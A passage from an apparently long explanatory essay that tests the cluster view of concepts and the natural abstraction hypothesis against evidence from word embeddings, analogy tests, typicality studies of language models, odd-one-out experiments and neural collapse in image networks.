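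People are a difficult case for the hypothesis, because they have nearly identical brains and still form different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding this, and some took the island for an emergency harbour. Wentworth accepts that minds will use different selections of natural abstractions, since a tribe that never sees snow won't need the concept. But he maintains that natural abstractions are separate from one another, so two minds that both have the concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. Claim 4 can therefore be tested more precisely by checking whether networks form many slightly different versions of the same concept, which would be a real problem for it. Concepts that one network has and another lacks count little against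 it.

### Whether matching patterns have the same subject

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if two networks arrange their inputs in the same way, it doesn't follow that both represent the same things in the world. They are arguing against the idea that networks converge because they are all approaching one underlying reality, but their argument also applies to clusters.

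They rely on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Suppose some state in an animal's brain occurs whenever it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. Most people would say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes a mistake. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in bad light", and if it represents that, there was no mistake. It also correlates with patterns of light on the retina. Correlation alone can't show which of these the state represents. Measures of agreement between networks can't show this either, because they only compare patterns of similarity.

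A common response, called *teleosemantics*, is that a state represents whatever evolution gave it the function of tracking. This would exclude networks, which did not evolve. But on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, a system can also acquire functions by learning from success and failure. Landau and Keren therefore ask researchers to identify which internal states carry content, how those states contribute to success or failure at a task, and how later parts of the system use them.

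How much this weakens the cluster view depends on how the network was trained. An image network that is penalised for labelling a horse as a dog is trained to get animals right, or at least pictures of them. A language model learning to predict text is trained to get the next word right. On Shea's approach, one might conclude that the model's "bird" cluster is primarily about how the word is used, which is the worry about wiggins again. That conclusion is probably too strong for a model later trained for other tasks. Still, the worry is a good reason to prefer experiments that change an internal state and observe what the network then does.

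### Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Yudkowsky appears to reject the natural abstraction hypothesis, although his cluster view might suggest that he would endorse it. Item 33 of his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI describes an AI's thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He added that whatever was going on inside GPT-3, a 2020 language model, very likely would not translate well into human thought. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) interprets him as rejecting the hypothesis and identifies this as the main source of their disagreement about AI. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's position a probability of about 10–20%.

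Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate. He expects an AI's concepts to noticeably match human ones when the concepts serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less of a match for concepts tied to what an agent can do, and the least for what he calls *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. His example is "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and an AI may have nothing like human effort. He also regards human values as heavily reflective.

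Several readers disputed this. One argued that a system that predicts people well would need some representation of their values, since those values affect what people do. That seems right, especially for a language model, which is trained entirely to predict what people write. But a system that uses a concept to predict people need not use it to organise its own plans.

The 2024 position fits the 2008 essays well. The essays use birds, bleggs and eye colours as examples, and Yudkowsky still expects some agreement on these. A concept like "easy to understand" groups things by their effect on a particular kind of mind, so other kinds of mind would find the boundary in a different place or have no use for one. The 2024 position therefore contradicts claim 5 for part of the human vocabulary but does not affect the other claims.

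The statement of 2022 is harder to reconcile with the essays. It doesn't strictly contradict them, because they allow for learners that start with different assumptions about which boundaries are simple, and never say that every mind will settle on human categories. But if nothing in an AI's thinking translated well into human terms, then either the world would allow many equally good sets of clusters, contrary to claim 4, or human words would mostly miss the good ones, contrary to claim 5. The cluster view would then explain very little about why people have the concepts they do.

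Finding the concept *bird* in a network counts against the 2022 wording but does little to settle the remaining disagreement, because Wentworth and Yudkowsky (as of 2024) both expect it. Looking for reflective concepts would be a better test, preferably in networks that did not learn them from human writing.

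## Word embeddings and the statistics they are built from

Word embeddings learn only from human writing, so they are weak evidence about the world itself. They are also old and simple by current standards. But researchers can write the embeddings' training objective as a formula, and so can work out which facts about a text put two words close together.

### From counts to vectors

"Robin" and "sparrow" appear near many of the same words, such as "nest" and "sing". Linguists have treated this as a clue to meaning since at least the 1950s, when Zellig Harris proposed that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. In 2013 a team at Google built a fast program, word2vec, on this idea. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes its best-known version, skip-gram, which uses each word in a text to predict the words within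 a few places on either side. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour.

Choosing among a million possible neighbours is slow, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced an easier task, negative sampling, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. For every real pair of a word and its neighbour, the program makes k fake pairs by replacing the neighbour with a random word, and the network learns to tell real pairs from fake ones. It computes x, the dot product of the two vectors (the multiply-and-add step in cosine similarity), and gives 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as the probability that the pair is real.

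Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out what value of x this training aims for. Suppose a text contains a million pairs, with "robin" as the middle word in 1,000 of them and "nest" as the neighbour in 2,000. By chance the two would meet twice, but in fact they meet 80 times. If k is 5, the network sees 80 real robin–nest pairs and about 10 fake ones, so its best answer is 80/90. That requires eˣ to be 8, which makes x about 2.08. In general, for a word w and a neighbour c, the target is

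w·c = log [P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k.

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the pair, which measures how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Here the ratio is 40, and log 40 − log 5 gives the same 2.08. The average PMI over all pairs, weighted by how common each pair is, is the mutual information that Yudkowsky used to decide whether a word is worth having. On belt B, for example, blue eggs and red cubes are each 1.64 times as common as they would be by chance (0.71 bits), and the mixtures are each 0.36 times as common (−1.47 bits). The weighted average is 0.32 bits. Word2vec measures association in the same way, but between words that occur together rather than between properties of an object.

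These targets form a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Levy and Goldberg used a copy of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their table has about 36 billion cells. Vectors with 1,000 entries each approximate it with about 380 million numbers, roughly 1% as many. The vectors make up two thin tables whose product approximates the big one, which mathematicians call *factorising* a matrix. The fit can't be exact with so few numbers, and training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on common ones.

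*GloVe*, a rival method from Stanford (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), counts how often each pair of words occurs together and fits vectors to the logarithms of the counts, with an added constant for each word and less weight on rare pairs. Its motivating example compares "ice" with "steam" in a text of six billion words. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. The ratios for "water" and "fashion" are closer to 1, at 1.36 and 0.96, because "water" is related to both words and "fashion" to neither. In a perfect fit, the dot product of the difference *ice* − *steam* and the neighbour vector for "solid" would be the logarithm of 8.9. The difference between two word vectors therefore encodes how much more or less likely other words are to occur near one than near the other.

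### Neighbours and parallel differences

Researchers noticed that related words, such as "France" and "Italy", have vectors that lie near each other. We would expect this if words with similar rows in the table get similar vectors, although Levy and Goldberg remark that they know of no formal proof for word2vec. This nearness doesn't show that the words form clusters, since points that form no clusters also have nearest neighbours.

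The more famous pattern is in the differences between word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen", so the step from "man" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 such questions, 8,869 about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar (great is to greater as tough is to what?). In one comparison of methods, they reported that skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions. Pennington and colleagues later reached 75% overall using 42 billion words of text.

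A method can do well at placing similar words near each other and badly at making the differences between words parallel. Levy and Goldberg compared word2vec with singular value decomposition, a standard piece of algebra that compresses a table while giving every cell equal weight. They applied the decomposition to a PMI table with the negative entries set to zero. At its best settings, it matched people's ratings of word similarity slightly better than word2vec did, with rank correlations of 0.69 against 0.67 on one set of word pairs and 0.74 against 0.72 on another. But on grammatical analogies, which test for parallel differences, it scored only 45%, against 63% for word2vec.

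### What the analogy test really measures

The accuracy figures depend on excluding the input words from the possible answers. For example, when the program looks for the word nearest to *king − man + woman*, it skips "king", "man" and "woman". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the input words as answers, using word2vec vectors built from web pages and Wikipedia. The program then returned the starting word ("king" in this example) 93% of the time and the word whose vector had been added ("woman") another 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, made the same change with Google's published vectors, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21%.

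Ruling out the words in the question is reasonable, since a person would do the same, but it lets a program succeed without using the difference between the word vectors. Linzen got 70% of the plurals right by returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word. Moving in the opposite direction, as if subtracting the plural instead of adding it, still worked for 45% of them, because "bananas" is so close to "banana" that nearly any small step leads to it. The usual method beat these shortcuts in every category, but by very different margins. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the steps are parallel, yet it reduced accuracy on well-known capitals from 90% to 53%.

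There is a further problem that matters more for the cluster view. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, point out that clusters alone can make differences look parallel. If all the countries lie in one region and all the capitals in another, every arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. To find out whether the space links France with Paris in particular, they compared the arrows for true pairs with arrows for shuffled pairs. Their *pairing consistency* score is 0.5 if the true arrows are no more parallel to one another than the shuffled ones, and 1 if every comparison favours the true pairs. These are the results for Google's word2vec vectors, on 40 relations with 50 word pairs each:

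| Kind of relation | Average cosine between arrows, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as singular to plural | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Forming new words with prefixes and suffixes | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Synonyms, antonyms and the like | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

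Inflection scores well, and the space does contain something like a direction for "plural". For facts about the world, most of the parallelism remains after the shuffling, so it comes mainly from two groups of words lying apart. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the regularities are real but that researchers should stop using the standard test to measure them. The low score for world facts is consistent with the cluster view, which predicts that groups will lie apart. But the Paris and Beijing example is weak evidence that the space has a "capital of" direction.

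### Words as lists of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of how words occur together to explain why differences between word vectors should be parallel. Some earlier theories assumed that words have true positions in a hidden space, that nearer words occur together more often, and that no direction in the space is special. Korchinski and colleagues object that in real text a few directions matter far more than the rest. Their model starts instead from lists of attributes, following psychology experiments in which people describe what a word refers to.

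The model represents each word as a list of d yes/no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, coded as +1 and −1. It assumes that each attribute independently affects which words occur together. In the simplest case, where yes and no are equally common, the chance that two words occur together is multiplied by 1 + s_k if they share a value on attribute k, and by 1 − s_k if they don't. Here s_k is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the attribute affects co-occurrence. The ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence for words i and j is therefore the product of these factors, one per attribute.

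Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log ratio = constant + γ₁a₁(i)a₁(j) + γ₂a₂(i)a₂(j) + … + γ_d a_d(i)a_d(j),

where a₁(i) is the value of attribute 1 for word i, and each γ_k equals ½ log[(1 + s_k)/(1 − s_k)]. Now give each word a vector whose entries are its attribute values, each multiplied by the square root of the matching γ. The dot product of two such vectors is the whole sum apart from the constant. Changing "female" from no to yes alters one entry by a fixed amount, whatever the other attributes are, so the step from "man" to "woman" is identical to the step from "king" to "queen".

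The model explains four things people had already observed in real embeddings. The explanations use *eigenvectors*, which are the patterns that make up a table, ranked by how much of it each one accounts for.

- The strongest patterns in a co-occurrence table already correspond to recognisable aspects of meaning. In the model, after one constant pattern, they are the attributes themselves, provided each attribute has a weak and similar effect.
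- Analogies improve as the vectors get more entries, then level off. Each new entry brings in another attribute until none is left.
- Analogies work better with the logarithm of the ratios than with the raw ratios. The raw product also generates patterns for combinations of attributes, such as royal-and-female, and these spoil the parallel steps. The logarithm removes them.
- Analogies survive even if someone deletes every direct co-occurrence of the pairs in question, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table, and the deletion affects only 256 cells. The female/male difference also shows up in how "king" and "queen" relate to all the other words.

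Korchinski and colleagues checked the model against counts from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Logarithms did better than raw ratios on Mikolov's analogy questions, and accuracy levelled off as the vectors gained dimensions. Deleting the direct co-occurrences of the tested pairs reduced accuracy only a little. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the model's analogies still worked very well after they randomly deleted 85% of the words, which removes almost 98% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise to the rest.

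This is a good explanation of why parallel steps can arise, but the Wikipedia check is less demanding than it sounds because the four facts were known beforehand and the model was built to fit them. The model also leaves out words with several senses, such as "bank", and attributes that apply only within a category, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its assumption that attributes are independent probably suits grammar best, since making a noun plural changes the meaning of most nouns in much the same way. That would fit the pairing scores, which are high for inflection and barely above chance for world facts.

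### Four words and two attributes

The appendix to the model uses "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" as an example, with royalty and sex as the only attributes. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and both attributes have s = 0.6, so that a match multiplies co-occurrence by 1.6 and a mismatch by 0.4. "King" and "queen" match on royalty and differ on sex, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 times as often as they would by chance.

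| Pair | Ratio to chance | Log₂ of ratio | After adding 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| King with another use of "king" | 2.56 | 1.36 | 2 |
| King and queen | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0 |
| King and man | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0 |
| King and woman | 0.16 | −2.64 | −2 |

Adding 0.64 removes the constant in the formula. The last column then exactly equals the dot products of the points man (−1, −1), woman (−1, 1), king (1, −1) and queen (1, 1), where the first coordinate is royalty and the second is femaleness. These points form a square, and *king − man* and *queen − woman* are both (2, 0), so the analogy holds exactly. If royalty affected co-occurrence more strongly than sex, the square would become a rectangle, with its opposite sides still parallel.

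The analogy works even though these words do not form clusters. Each corner has one word, so no corner is more crowded than another. By Yudkowsky's coding argument, a special word for royal women would not shorten messages unless queens share some further trait, just as a word for blue eggs does not shorten them on belt A.

Clusters appear only if some combinations are more common than others. Take a vocabulary of 200 animal words, and replace royalty and sex with "feathered" and "winged", which tend to go together. Suppose 82 words have both attributes, 82 have neither, 18 have only the first, and 18 have only the second, the same proportions as on belt B. If the log ratio for each pair of corners stays the same, the corners don't move and the opposite sides remain parallel, but two opposite corners now hold 82% of the words.

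More attributes make the effect much sharper. If ten yes/no attributes are independent and evenly split, two randomly chosen words differ on five of them on average, and the words form no distinct groups. Suppose instead that there are two kinds of word with opposite usual values on every attribute, and that each attribute takes its kind's usual value 90% of the time. Two words of the same kind then differ on 1.8 attributes on average, and words of different kinds on 8.2. The random deletions in Korchinski's simulation would not produce this grouping, since they leave the attributes uncorrelated.

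So parallel differences that survive the shuffling test are evidence that a space represents some attributes separately, but they do not show whether those attributes go together. The king–queen example, the most famous result about word vectors, therefore gives the cluster view very little support. Evidence for clusters has to come from the neighbourhoods, specifically from words being dense in some regions and sparse between them.

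### Whether the space describes things or talk

In thingspace, each robin is a point and the word "robin" names a region, but word2vec represents the word "robin" as a single point. A group containing "robin", "sparrow" and "eagle" may therefore be evidence about whether *bird* is a good category, but it can't show that individual robins form a cluster, because the network has no separate points for them.

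Mikolov and colleagues say that a word's vector can be seen as representing the distribution of contexts in which the word appears, so the points don't record properties of birds directly, either. Some of what the vectors capture reflects the language rather than the world. "Bank" has a single vector for both its river and money senses, and the meaning of "Air Canada" can't easily be obtained by combining the vectors for "air" and "Canada."

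The vectors also contain stereotypes. In a much-quoted example, word2vec completes "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse". Nissim and colleagues found that the program returns "doctor" when it is allowed to repeat a word from the question, so this example is misleading. They stress, however, that other methods do find human biases in word embeddings. Those biases are a real counterpart of the unlucky wiggins.

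Even when trained on the same text, word vectors are laid out differently depending on how many neighbouring words the program takes into account. Linzen compared windows of two and ten words on either side. The narrow window scored 70% against 44% on verb endings, in pairs like "decrease" and "decreases", while the wide window scored 68% against 42% on matching American cities with their states. Nearby words give more information about grammar, and distant words give more about subject matter. Neither layout is the correct one, so a claim that some words form a cluster should at least hold under both.

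Writers on LessWrong have linked word2vec to thingspace, sometimes through Wittgenstein's idea of *language games*, in which a word's meaning lies in how people use it. That idea fits word2vec well, since word2vec learns only from how words are used, but it leaves out Yudkowsky's claim that the clusters exist before people talk about them. A more useful suggestion from the same discussions is to repeat the clustering with different random starts, samples of data and algorithms, and to trust the groups that keep appearing. This would filter out clusters produced by the choice of method, but not clusters like the wiggins that exist only in what people write.

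## Comparing network clusters with human categories

Psychologists have recorded people's categories in detail since the 1970s, so researchers can check whether the same groups appear among a network's vectors. Shani, Soffer and colleagues did this for more than 40 language models in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They digitised two classic data sets by Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). Together, these contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, furniture and clothing, with people's ratings of how typical each item is.

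### Sorting words without labels

Most of the models were *decoders*, such as Llama, which predict the next word from the words before it. A few were *encoders*, such as BERT, which read a whole passage at once and turn it into vectors. Word2vec and GloVe served as a baseline. The largest model had 72 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters.

Shani and colleagues took vectors from a model's *input embeddings*, which it looks up for each word before it takes context into account, and from its activations at each later layer as it processed a short sentence such as "This is a robin." They then used k-means to sort the items into as many groups as there were human categories, without giving it the category labels.

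The score for the match is *adjusted mutual information* (AMI). Knowing an item's k-means group gives some information about its human category, but even random groups give a little, especially when they are small. AMI subtracts the average for random groups of the same sizes:

AMI = (I − I_chance) / (H − I_chance),

where I is the mutual information between the two groupings and H is the average of their entropies. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0.

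Suppose k-means sorts four birds and four fruits into two groups of four, with one bird and one fruit in the wrong group. The mutual information is 0.19 bits out of a possible 1, but random groups would average 0.11, so the AMI is only 0.08. With 40 birds, 40 fruits and the same share of mistakes, random groups would average about 0.01 bits and the AMI would be 0.18. To reach an AMI of 0.55 with two large, equal groups, k-means would have to place about 90% of the items correctly.

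The models averaged about 0.45 with their input embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layers. Picking the best layer by the same score inflates the second figure slightly. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2vec and GloVe scored close to the best layers of much newer models. The categories therefore seem to be visible in which words occur together, and a larger network seems to add little.

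The figure of 0.45 needs some caution because a table in the paper's appendix gives much lower scores for input embeddings. BERT-large scores 0.16 to 0.27, depending on the data set, and most decoders score below 0.1. Scores this low cannot average 0.45. The table also contains negative values for an uncorrected version of the score, which by definition cannot be negative, so at least part of the table is wrong.

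Tracking a single model through training is more informative about where the groups come from. Shani and colleagues examined 57 saved versions of OLMo-7B, a decoder whose developers published its intermediate stages. Its AMI began near zero, rose to about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, and then increased slowly. The network therefore acquired the groups by learning to predict text, which supports claim 2, that a learner will find clusters without being told the categories. The match with human vocabulary is less informative, as it is for any network trained on human writing.

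### Typical and untypical members

Besides sorting items correctly, a learner should show a gradient within each category, from robins at the bright centre to penguins at the dim edge (claim 3). Shani and colleagues tested this by computing the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and comparing the results with people's typicality ratings. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the items in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. These are the figures for the input embeddings of some of the models:

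| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The paper's main text reports a score of 0.38 for BERT, from the smallest data set, and scores below 0.15 for most decoders. The layers that were best at sorting items into categories were usually worse at ranking them. At its best sorting layer, BERT-large scored −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

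If that is right, it counts against claim 3. But the test only detects a gradient if it appears as closeness to the category's name. People say "pull up a chair" and hardly ever "pull up some furniture", so the two words can appear in different contexts even though a chair is an excellent example of furniture. The middle of the group might be a better reference point than the name. The captions of the paper's typicality tables describe measuring from the middle, contrary to the main text.

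The difference between the two probably matters little. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, tried both on 27 categories and got comparable results. Their human data came from people who listed as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds, and an item's typicality was the share of people who named it. The best language model, a small one called MiniLM, averaged 0.43. GloVe averaged 0.42, but word2vec averaged only 0.22, much lower than in the other study. A model's score evidently depends on which measure of human typicality researchers use.

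Cosine similarity may also be the wrong way to measure typicality. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses simplified networks that learn a separate axis for each distinction between categories, and defines an item's typicality as its position along that axis. Suppose the first coordinate separates birds from other animals and the second records how often an animal visits gardens. A robin might be at (3, 3) and a penguin at (1, 0). The robin is three times as far along the bird axis, but its cosine similarity to that axis is only 0.71, while the penguin's is 1 because its second coordinate is zero, so cosine similarity would rank the penguin as the more typical bird.

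### Asking the model

Researchers can instead look at how a model treats typical and untypical items. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested language models on statements about category membership and on inferences from one member of a category to others, and found that typicality had a moderate influence. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) kept a prompt fixed except for the item and measured the probability the model gave to the category word. This probability rose with typicality in nearly all categories for every model, though the strength of the effect varied greatly between categories.

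Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to answer as a 35-year-old living in a particular country and rate how typical each item was of its category from 1 to 10. Across eight categories, the average correlation between its rankings and those of native speakers was 0.69 in English, 0.74 in French, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish, and 0.17 in Portuguese, where the human data came from children.

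These correlations are far higher than most of those from raw vectors. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which explained typicality using robins and penguins as the example. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of typicality experiments. Still, a model that can rank fruit roughly as French people do must have the information somewhere. The low cosine scores for decoders are therefore better evidence about where to look for typicality than about whether the models encode it. A direct test would take both measurements from the same model, which the two studies do not do.

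People's typicality rankings also vary between languages. Gupta and colleagues found correlations between pairs of languages ranging from 0.25 to 0.71, with English and French the closest pair. The median correlation across pairs was 0.15 for vegetables and 0.77 for vehicles. These comparisons are rough because they use only the items that all five data sets share, often about ten per category. But they suggest that what people consider typical depends partly on what they grow, eat and see. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that a model trained on text in many languages perfectly match the rankings of Rosch's American students.

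### Choosing the odd one out

Typicality tests also need a category to begin with. Researchers can avoid this by showing people three objects, asking which is the odd one out, and using many such choices to infer a space that represents how similar the objects are. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which belong together if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine.

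In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put about 4.7 million of these questions to each of two models, covering 1,854 everyday objects. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. More than 12,000 people had already answered the same questions online. For each set of answers, Du and colleagues fitted 66 non-negative numbers to every object to predict which object would be left out.

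The researchers then assigned each of 1,112 objects, drawn from 18 categories, to the category with the nearest centre. This gave the right category 83% of the time for ChatGPT-3.5, 78% for Gemini and 87% for people, against about 10% by chance. The test is easier than k-means because human labels determine the centres. Still, the models' choices produced a space in which human categories are compact, even though nobody told the models to consider categories when choosing.

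Many of the 66 dimensions had recognisable meanings, such as animals, food or electronics, and 38 appeared in some form in all three spaces. The differences were mostly about appearance. People had dimensions for red, white and black and for tubular shapes, while the models had narrower groups such as frozen treats and livestock. ChatGPT-3.5 was given only descriptions, so it is unsurprising that it had no dimension for red or black, but Gemini was given the photographs and had none either. It took 7 to 13 dimensions per object to predict people's choices nearly as well as the full set did, compared with 3 to 8 for ChatGPT-3.5's choices. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may make fuller use of images.

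For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues also checked whether a model's choices give a more human-like space than the cosines between its vectors. For Qwen2-VL, which handles both pictures and text, the correlation with human similarities was 0.70 for its choices and 0.42 for its vectors. This is not a clean comparison, because the vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, whereas the choices came from the whole model. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the correlation was barely higher for the choices (0.51) than for the vectors (0.49).

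How a model is asked about similarity can also change its answer. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) recovered similarities from a model's lists of objects' features, its triplet choices, and its direct ratings of pairs. The model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in people's pairwise ratings, and its triplet choices for 69%. Its pairwise ratings accounted for 51% of that variation, and for just 14% of the variation in the distances implied by people's triplet choices. People's answers were much more consistent across the three tasks.

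At least in that model, how close two objects were depended on the task, which makes it harder to treat a model as having a single thingspace that researchers can measure. A cluster is more convincing if it appears both in the vectors and in several kinds of judgement.

### Whether human categories are inefficient

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress information more efficiently than people do, and that people give up compactness in their categories to preserve richer meaning. If this is true, it matters a great deal for the cluster view. Yudkowsky treats efficiency as a mark of a good concept in his coding argument, so human words would be second-rate by that standard.

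Their measure adds two costs for a grouping C of a set of items X:

L = I(X;C) + β × spread.

Shani and colleagues call the first term *complexity*. It is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. Eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit, because knowing the group cuts eight possibilities to four. The *spread* is the average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group. Putting every item in its own group makes the spread zero but the complexity as large as possible, while a single group does the reverse. β is the weight on spread, which the researchers set to 1. A lower L is better, and the groups that k-means found in the models' vectors had a lower L than the human categories for every number of groups the researchers tried.

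K-means groups points so as to reduce the spread within each cluster. Shani and colleagues ran it on a model's vectors and then measured spread among the same vectors, so the human categories were almost certain to score worse. For example, suppose a network places six animals on a line, with the robin at 0, sparrow at 1, eagle at 2, penguin at 6, otter at 7 and seal at 8. K-means with two groups puts the penguin with the otter and seal, while people put it with the birds. If another space gave more weight to feathers and eggs, and so moved only the penguin, to 3, k-means would group it with the birds too.

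| Grouping | Complexity | L with the penguin at 6 | L with the penguin at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin with otter and seal | 1.00 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| Penguin with the birds | 0.92 | 4.46 | 1.83 |

The human grouping looks inefficient in the network's space but scores much better in the other space, so the result depends on which distances are used. A poor score in the network's space therefore can't show whether people's categories are inefficient or simply follow different distances from the model's.

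The value of β is a smaller problem. Doubling every entry in a model's vectors multiplies the spread by four and leaves the complexity unchanged, so a β of 1 means something different for each model unless the researchers first put the vectors on a common scale. Shani and colleagues also found no relation between L and 13 models' scores on a broad test of knowledge. They take this as a sign that capability does not come from compression, but it could equally mean that L does not measure anything the models' performance depends on.

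A fairer test would score both groupings in a space based on people's perceptions. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) did something close to this for colour in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. They compared the complexity of a language's colour words with how accurately those words convey the colour a speaker has in mind. Colour vocabularies in different languages were close to the best possible compromise between the two, and differed mainly in how they balanced added complexity against added accuracy.

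That result supports Yudkowsky's account of words as an efficient code, at least for colour. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) reports some evidence that human-like categories can also emerge in language models through the same principle of efficiency, although some leading models ended up with simpler systems than people use. Whether models compress too much therefore seems to vary by model.

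### Groups that labels impose

Image networks are a clear case of training creating clusters. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks to classify images from seven standard collections, and continued long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. During this phase, the activations in the final hidden layer settled into a very regular pattern, which they call *neural collapse*.

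The network's representations of training images with the same label converge towards one point, their class average. The class averages move as far apart as they can while keeping equal distances from the overall centre and equal angles between them. With C classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from that centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). The averages of three classes form an equilateral triangle, with a cosine of −0.5, while ten classes have a cosine of about −0.11. By the end of training, the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

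These clusters are poor evidence for the cluster view because the labels produce them, even though no clusters could be denser or better separated. Full collapse on CIFAR-10, one of the collections, would put cats exactly as far from dogs as from trucks, although cats and dogs look much more alike. A large enough network can memorise even arbitrary labels, so photographs of "wiggins" could presumably end up at a single point too.

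Collapse would also remove typicality. If every photograph labelled "bird" goes to the same point, penguins are no farther from the centre than robins. Giving robins and penguins separate labels would not restore typicality, because equally spaced classes are all equally far from their common average. This may partly explain why image networks trained on the labelled ImageNet collection did so badly in the typicality study by Vemuri and colleagues, where the best averaged 0.15 and most were below 0.1. The explanation is tentative because Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on the training images themselves, while the typicality study used new photographs from the web.

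This effect should be mostly absent from language models. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), neural collapse requires that near-identical inputs have the same correct answer and that training continues past zero error. Text doesn't meet these conditions, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. The groups of birds and furniture inside language models must come from something else.

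Researchers who want to find groups that come from the images need networks that learn without labels. SimCLR, a method from 2020, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and to push the vectors of different photographs apart. Photographs of two robins count as different, so training does nothing directly to bring their vectors together. If robins still cluster, it is probably because they look alike in ways that survive the alterations. The method has its own assumptions, since changing the colours teaches the network to rely less on colour.

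So far, the clusters from this method match human categories only weakly. Du and colleagues applied their odd-one-out analysis to SimCLR, using cosine distances between its image vectors to make each choice. The resulting space had less information about categories than the spaces from people or language models, and very few of its dimensions related to meaning. This counts somewhat against claim 1, that the data contain dense clusters. But results from one 2020 method cannot settle what images contain, and later label-free networks may match human categories better.

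*Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* makes a more careful comparison, using pictures of human actions instead of objects. It compares SimCLR with a small version of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. The two had the same visual design and trained on the same 15 million images, but only CLIP saw captions. Both captured some of the pattern in people's judgements, but less well than a larger CLIP model. Since the small CLIP fell short even with captions, the lack of them cannot be the only reason for SimCLR's weak results.

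## Concepts as directions, shapes and hierarchies inside language models

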